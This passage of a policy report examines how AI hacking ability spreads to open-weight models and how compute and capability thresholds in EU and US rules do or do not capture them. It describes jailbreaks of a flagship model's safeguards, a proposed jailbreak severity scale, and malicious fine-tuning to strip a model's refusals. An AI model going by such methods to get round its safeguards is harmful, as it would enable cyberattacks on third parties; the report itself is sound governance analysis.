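The lag also varies with the type of task. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, its August model, to find vulnerabilities by practising in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The CyberGym comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability, because Fable 5's safeguards block many security requests and could have lowered Fable 5's score. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed releasing the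 weights because of the hacking risk.

If open-weight models are always about five months behind closed-weight models, they improve as fast as those models did five months earlier, including any sudden jump, so a steady lag doesn't keep them at a safe level. In June, the best open-weight model stalled on average at step 11 of an attack on a weakly defended network. By October, an open-weight model could sometimes get through a network with antivirus and other standard protections. Open-weight models had made the jump that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring. In July, AISI had said it couldn't predict from its results whether this would happen.

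The gap in ability is roughly the lag in months multiplied by the leaders' rate of progress, so it widens when progress speeds up, even if the lag stays the same. This is how Kimi K3 could be only months behind and still fail to run code by exploiting any of 41 flaws, while the leaders did so with 20.

At the end of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was likewise already available when K3.1 Pro came out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI thinks that during 2027 open-weight models will probably reach the level closed-weight models had in late 2026.

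### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is one proposed explanation for how Chinese developers stay so close. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Graphistry's researchers suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

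The Decoder suggested that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's collected answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on them would pick up Claude's programming skills without its hacking skills. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards off, so they measured abilities that nobody could have copied through the public service.

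This fits the July results, but so do simpler explanations. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks, or the token limit may have held it back. The dates make the claim about Fable 5 in particular harder to support. Anthropic's customers could use that model for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Less than three weeks of access is enough to collect data for a late stage of training, but Fable 5 can't have been the source of most of Kimi K3's ability. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

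The White House argued in an April memorandum that distilled models seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks but don't reproduce their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave GLM 5.1's hacking ability as an example.

Later models make it harder to explain the hacking results by distillation alone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai added data and practice environments to make the model better at security work. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a model available only to vetted organisations, three months after Kimi K3 had done poorly, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. If Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Claude's classifiers had stopped Moonshot from distilling that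 ability, more post-training made up for much of the weakness. None of this establishes whether Moonshot used Claude's outputs, and Moonshot may well have used them for other skills.

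## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

Unlike the June export order, which named two products, a compute threshold covers every model whose training took more than a set number of operations, whoever developed it. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in laws in California and New York. Training compute is attractive to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before a model exists. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and some of the open-weight models that did well in hacking tests probably fall below both thresholds.

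### The European rule

The AI Act gives extra duties to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". In principle, the EU's test is about capability, and compute serves as evidence of it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

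According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Companies plan their computing power well ahead, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of training compute before the main training run starts.

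A developer can rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Safeguards aren't grounds for rebuttal, so Anthropic couldn't remove Fable 5 from this class by citing its classifiers.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the Act's criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

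The guidelines count everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model, so names matter little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be one model under the Act because they share the same underlying model. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview would presumably also count as one model. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

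Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models, order corrective measures, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had described the models in this class as the work of a handful of companies. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, but the Commission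 had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait.

### The American rules

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to mislead.

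California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

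New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 judged developers by their spending on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act replaces the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million.

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
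|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the fullest duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

Unlike the EU's law, California's doesn't let officials extend the rules to a dangerous model below the compute threshold, or let a developer win an exemption for a harmless model above it. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

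### Estimating training compute

For a large language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

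A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the European threshold and a thirty-seventh of the American ones.

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Kimi K2, the open-weight model Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and only these active parameters add to the training compute. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place K2 far over the European threshold.

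Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, is a larger model of the same kind. Z.ai reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers can also work from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

OpenAI reported that training its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. In a worked example, the European Commission assumes that an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in practice. On those assumptions, training GPT-OSS-120b used about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in about 23 days.

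| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the source of the GPT-4 figure. The estimates for Kimi K2 and GLM-5 cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, so the totals that count under the law would be higher. This hardly matters for K2, because Moonshot would have had to more than triple its compute to cross the European line. GLM-5 would have crossed it with about 46% more compute, so its successors GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 could be on either side. The K2 estimate can't be used for the later models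 Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which may have taken far more compute.

### Better algorithms

As training methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor g each year. An ability that first took C operations then drops below a threshold T after

log(C / T) / log(g) years

If g is 3, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP comes within reach of a 10^25 training run in about two years.

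Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing models below it that have the abilities lawmakers were worried about.

Raising the threshold only addresses the problem of too many models exceeding it. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. This would let regulators concentrate on fewer developers, but models between 10^25 and 10^26 would then be covered only if the Commission designated them.

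The threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover a fixed level of ability, but rise if it is meant to cover only the leading models of the day. In its guidelines, the Commission takes the second view and says that high-impact capabilities aren't a fixed level. On this reading, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could fall outside the class within a few years because newer models had overtaken it. That would be reasonable if defences had improved enough by then, but the Act doesn't make this a condition.

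### Distillation

A developer can use distillation to give a small model much of a large one's ability with far less compute. The guidelines require developers to count the operations that generate private training data, even for outputs they discard, but let them leave out the compute used to train the large model.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model with 200 billion active parameters, then uses that model to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, so the data requires 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the company trains the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on this data, the smaller model's total comes to about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well below the European threshold, even though the model that generated the data was trained with five times the threshold amount.

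The rule is harder to apply when another company owns the large model, as in the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. Moonshot would have to count the operations that produced Claude's answers, but it couldn't calculate that number without knowing Claude's size.

California's definition doesn't mention distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. A rule like this still applies when distillation passes an ability from one model to another, but applying it requires proof of where the training data came from.

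### Fine-tuning and reused weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose. Both the EU and California count a developer's own fine-tuning towards a model's compute total, but that total measures only the amount of training. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would include the operations that Moonshot added to Kimi K3 but would not show that this extra training more than doubled the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test.

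Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification changes the model significantly. The European Commission's rule of thumb for a significant change is one that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2, a third is about 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning K2 on a billion tokens of hacking exercises would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five thousand times less. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a deliberate choice to spare most people who adapt models.

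If a model is already in the systemic-risk class, its original developer must at least consider small modifications by outsiders when assessing its risks. Nobody has that duty for a model below the threshold unless the Commission designates it.

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified four techniques developers could use to exploit how compute is counted toward thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists them as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a bigger one, and using more compute when the model is running. The Commission's guidelines partly close off the second and third, because a developer who starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them.

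### Compute at the time of use

None of the thresholds counts the compute used to run a finished model. Ansari considers this the clearest gap in the law, because a model can make up for a smaller training run by reasoning for longer or trying many times. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure how much training compute the methods can replace.

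AISI's runs of "The Last Ones", which models finished only with large token budgets, are better evidence that compute at the time of use matters. They also suggest how hard it would be to regulate. For a model the size of Kimi K2, processing 100 million tokens takes about

2 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP

leaving aside the extra work of handling long texts. That is less than a four-hundred-thousandth of K2's training compute. A threshold low enough to catch one such attack would also catch an enormous amount of ordinary work. A cloud company could in principle watch for suspicious use, but not on somebody's own machines.

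### *Small models, big threats*

Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that rules aimed at high-compute models leave serious gaps for small ones. Puri, a researcher at RAND, looked at more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and averaged their scores on six general benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

The second part of the paper estimates how much computing power four kinds of abuse would take. Puri based the four on real cases: a 2015 email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million, a network of fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum, phone scams with cloned voices, and the mass production of fake nude images. He measured how many operations small models need to generate the text, sound and pictures, varied the size of each campaign at random, and widened the range tenfold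 in both directions. Even the highest estimates would need no more than ten Nvidia V100s, old chips that together sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

Puri asked whether governments could restrict computing power enough to stop such campaigns, and concluded that doing so would also stop ordinary research and business. He reports that all five legitimate workloads he examined need more compute than any of the campaigns, but his own figures don't support this. Generating 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, with a model of 2 to 30 billion parameters, takes roughly 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 operations. He estimates that a day of spam filtering at a large company takes only 10^14 to 10^15. Still, the compute needs of campaigns and legitimate work overlap, which is enough to support his conclusion that a limit on computing power can't separate them.

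The paper is weaker evidence about training-compute thresholds than its argument suggests. Puri measured the size of models, not their training compute, and a tenfold fall in size doesn't mean a tenfold fall in compute. A small model can take more compute than a larger one if it is trained on more text. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10^22.

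The simulations also assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this, although he cites experiments in which people found small models' output persuasive or hard to tell from the real thing. None of the simulations involves breaking into a network, so they don't show whether a small model could do what Mythos did. Puri makes a good case that a compute threshold won't prevent cheap fraud and disinformation, but California's law, at least, is about much larger harms.

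### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They concede that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and argue that regulators should use it only to identify models for further scrutiny. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what precautions each model needs. They think compute is the best available measure for this limited purpose because it correlates with ability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it to some extent.

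Sara Hooker argued in the same year that such thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her case, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, more compute does not always mean more risk, and much depends on how people use a model after training. Both sides agree that compute is a poor final measure of danger, but they disagree about whether it is reliable enough even as a first filter. The answer depends on which models the filter misses.

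The strongest part of the defence is timing, because evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. The US government acted against Fable 5 only after its launch. A notice before training would have given officials months to prepare. They wouldn't have learned about Amazon's bypass from it, since a compute total contains no information about safeguards.

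Advance notice matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The Act also covers foreign developers who offer their models in the EU, and under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public download site counts as offering it. A company like Moonshot therefore can't avoid the European rule by being based in China.

The claim that compute is hard to dispute is only partly true. Two engineers with the same records should get similar totals, while two evaluators with different harnesses may not get similar results. But Ansari notes that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. This margin matters little for Kimi K2, but a developer could in good faith place a model with a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 on either side of the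 threshold.

Compute thresholds benefit small developers. A university group or start-up that trains a model with 10^23 FLOP knows at once that it's far below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold, and doesn't have to pay for hacking tests to prove it. The American revenue tests make duties depend on the company as well as the model. That is a sensible way to match duties to a developer's means, but a company's revenue has little to do with how much damage its model could do. A developer with $400 million in revenue could release the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and have lighter duties in California than a richer rival offering an equally capable model through a monitored service.

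The compute threshold works about as its defenders intend for the closed-weight models of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training compute, but GPT-4 was already above the European threshold in 2023, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 almost certainly are too. The threshold gives both developers the same duties, whereas the export order covered only one of them. The threshold doesn't measure how much better Mythos was at writing exploits, which is left to the evaluations that follow.

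The compute thresholds also missed some open-weight models, though at first this did little harm. Kimi K2 was below both thresholds, but even its successor, K2 Thinking, was well behind the best closed-weight models at hacking. GPT-OSS-120b was also below both thresholds, and it had needed AISLE's help to succeed on the OpenBSD flaw.

GLM-5.2 is a more serious miss. This open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6, a recent American flagship, on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, but it almost certainly fell below the American thresholds of 10^26 operations. To exceed them, Z.ai would have had to use about fifteen times as much compute as it used on GLM-5, which it had released four months earlier, and that is very unlikely.

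The model may also have been below the European compute threshold, but the Commission can still designate a model if somebody tests it and raises the alarm. AISI did so here and had published its results by July, without needing a compute threshold to choose which models to test.

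## Rules written as capability levels

A capability threshold applies to any model that testers find can do a specified task, regardless of who built it or how much training it took, so it doesn't need compute as a proxy. In principle, it covers equally capable models that a restriction naming one product would miss. But somebody still has to choose which models to test, and many of these rules define the level by comparison with other models, so the leading model tends to be named again.

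### The companies' thresholds

Developers wrote most existing capability thresholds for themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | It gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats |
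| OpenAI, Critical | It builds working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention" | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm | It gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add severe harm |
| Anthropic, lower | None | It can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
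| Anthropic, upper | None | It can significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development for a model with Critical capability. Google DeepMind reviews whether it has reduced the risks enough before it launches a model that has reached a threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for a compelling argument that the model doesn't make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Each company can go ahead if it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

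OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm would result. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, although Anterola and colleagues think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger.

The gap in Anthropic's column is odd because the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public over its hacking ability. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed hacking as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, two months before the company withheld the model. OpenAI had a written level for hacking, placed GPT-5.5 at that level, and sold the model to the public with safeguards. Anthropic therefore imposed the tighter restriction without a hacking threshold in its policy, through a decision about one named model.

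### How a level reached particular models

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what its policy then called AI Safety Level 3, which meant classifiers aimed at weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower biological threshold, though it hadn't concluded that the model had done so. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at Level 2.

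Two months later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT agent, a product in which a model could browse the web and run programs on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High for biology but acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anterola and colleagues record the same reasoning for GPT-5, and OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

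This caution makes sense because a test score is only a lower bound on ability. But whether a developer can rule out a dangerous capability depends on the evidence as much as on the model. A developer with better tests might clear a model that another developer would have to treat as dangerous.

Anthropic's later decisions are good evidence that a capability level can apply to successive models. In September 2025, it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 Level 3 protections, which Sonnet 4 had not had four months earlier. Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October, stayed at Level 2. In April 2026, Anthropic treated both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as above the lower biological threshold. A rule that named Opus 4 would have needed an amendment each time. However, Haiku's lower level was a judgement about chemical and biological weapons, not hacking, and Haiku 4.5 was one of the eight models that reproduced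 the exploit behind the June export order.

The upper biological threshold was worded too broadly. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that, taken literally, the text implied that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people trying to make novel weapons. It said this very literal reading did not match the risk the policy was about, and that it would probably revise the wording. It still declared that Opus 4.7 had not passed the threshold. Anthropic also found the lower threshold too loosely specified to judge with confidence.

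When the literal wording covered many models, Anthropic questioned the wording. It may well be right about the risk, since "significant help" could include explaining a textbook. But a threshold constrains its author very little if the author decides what it was supposed to mean after the tests.

A company's capability levels also apply only to its own models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High for hacking, again as a precaution. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. It did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks, but nobody was responsible under OpenAI's framework for deciding whether it was High.

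### OpenAI's worst-case test of GPT-OSS

OpenAI had to apply its capability levels to an open-weight model in August 2025, when it released GPT-OSS. The usual tests would have been of little use, because they measure the model as the developer ships it, and anyone could retrain GPT-OSS to remove its refusals or add dangerous skills. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker might make it, a process it called malicious fine-tuning.

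OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It also trained the model to solve capture-the-flag hacking tasks with the tools of a coding agent. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had classed below High in both biology and hacking. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

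The comparison with o3 places GPT-OSS below a level, and that conclusion would hold even if no other open-weight model existed. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, the danger that one release adds to what people can already get. Marginal risk is the right quantity for deciding whether withholding a particular model would achieve anything, but a standing rule based on it lets small increases add up. If every developer may exceed the best available open model by a small margin m, then after ten releases the best open model can be 10m above the starting point, even though every release passed the test.

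Both comparisons also depended on how well OpenAI retrained the model. An attacker with more money, or with a better method a year later, might get more out of the same weights. Still, OpenAI tried to find the most that others could get the model to do, and it named what it was comparing the model with. Few of the findings about hacking in 2026 included both steps.

### The executive order of 2 June

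The US government adopted a capability threshold of its own ten days before it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to build classified tests of AI hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

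Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They can then work with the government to choose those partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) points out that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other firms' models.

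Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers' participation in the testing programme is voluntary, but the NSA must maintain the benchmark whether or not anyone volunteers. If a developer would never submit its open-weight model, the NSA can download the model and run the tests without asking.

Classifying such tests makes sense because developers can't train their models on tasks they haven't seen, and a public list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. But a developer may not know where the threshold is, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats two equally capable models alike. This was the main complaint about the June export order, and a secret threshold doesn't resolve it.

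### The framework after 1 August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline but didn't publish it. The Next Web reported that the framework was unclassified but that the tests and the threshold were classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a White House briefing for companies on 4 August.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials asked companies for models close to release rather than early checkpoints. That should avoid a repeat of the confusion over Mythos Preview, whose published scores at first came from a weaker checkpoint than the one its users had. Testing models this late also leaves less time to fix whatever the testers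 find.

Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which partly draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state-of-the-art, but that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very likely be covered. Companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. So a rule that began as a capability level had a fairly predictable list of names attached to it two months later. This is mostly because of the phrase "state-of-the-art", which, like the European Commission's reading of "high-impact capabilities", lets a model drop out once newer ones overtake it.

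The framework did not cover open-weight models, and it explicitly excluded models once their developers had released them. Fortune (2026) noted that this seemed to exclude the releases that worried Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A framework for voluntary cooperation was unlikely to reach those companies anyway. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The government had considered other tools for Chinese models, including trade blacklisting and making American companies that host them liable for breaches.

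The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. The lifecycles do differ, but that difference is a reason against the exemption. A developer can still fix or switch off a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, but a finding can change who gets an open-weight model only in the weeks before release.

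Officials seem to have had doubts as well. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that they told companies at the same briefing that they were considering an extension to open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that outsiders still could not establish which models the framework covers.

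Ten days after that article, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. Under the definition that companies heard in August, only Mythos 5 would be eligible for review. Extending the definition to open models would remove that obstacle, but Moonshot would still have to volunteer for review.

### Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools

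The export order exposed the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreak severity. On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic proposed four criteria that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It later published a fuller draft, which rates Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

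Two of the criteria concern what an attacker gains. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond tools they already have, including weaker AI models. *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. The other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and *discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

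Capability gain counts for more than the other factors. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that leads a model to find it today scores zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

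The scale's measure of capability gain directly addresses the mistake that critics saw in the export order. In Anthropic's own comparison, eight other models reproduced the exploit from Amazon's report, so Fable 5's capability gain would be at or near zero. A government using the scale would have had to ask what Fable 5 added before acting against it.

The rule that a zero ends the scoring has a weakness, though. A jailbreak demonstrated on known or planted flaws, like those in Amazon's report, will tend to score zero for capability gain because other models can find those flaws too. Scoring then stops before anyone considers breadth, the criterion most relevant to whether the same technique would work on harder targets. Reviewers can use their discretion to raise the level, but this helps only if they suspect a problem. It would be better to run an experiment like the one proposed in *The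 Once and Future Fable 3* before scoring the gain.

Anthropic uses the same moving baseline in Fable 5's safeguards. The classifiers are meant to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic considers it low-risk to find flaws that other models can already find, though it still blocks many such requests as a safety margin. When a rival releases a better model, some requests therefore move from high-uplift to low-risk, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed.

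A jailbreak of a flagship model therefore becomes less severe as open-weight models catch up. In June, a bypass that exposed all of Mythos 5's skill at network attacks would have given attackers a new capability. By November, they could get similar performance on AISI's ranges from K3.1 Pro, which needed no jailbreak. The bypass would then get a lower severity score, which would correctly reflect how much it added but would not mean that networks were any safer.

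OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote fixed baselines into parts of their frameworks. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's hacking threshold is defined by harm relative to a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline is useful for deciding which models need watching, because the tenth model to reach a level counts as much as the first. Under a moving baseline, only the first model counts fully, usually a company's flagship, so this kind of baseline is more useful for judging whether a particular restriction would achieve anything.

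### Deriving a level from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum threshold that every developer would have to respect and outsiders could check. For hacking, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the damage per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain fraud, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million. If a model lets them make 1,200 attempts and raises the success rate to 6%, the harm is $72 million, so the model has added $22 million.

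For an attack with several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each one, so small improvements at each stage compound. With five stages, a 60% chance at each gives an overall chance of about 8%, while 80% gives about 33%.

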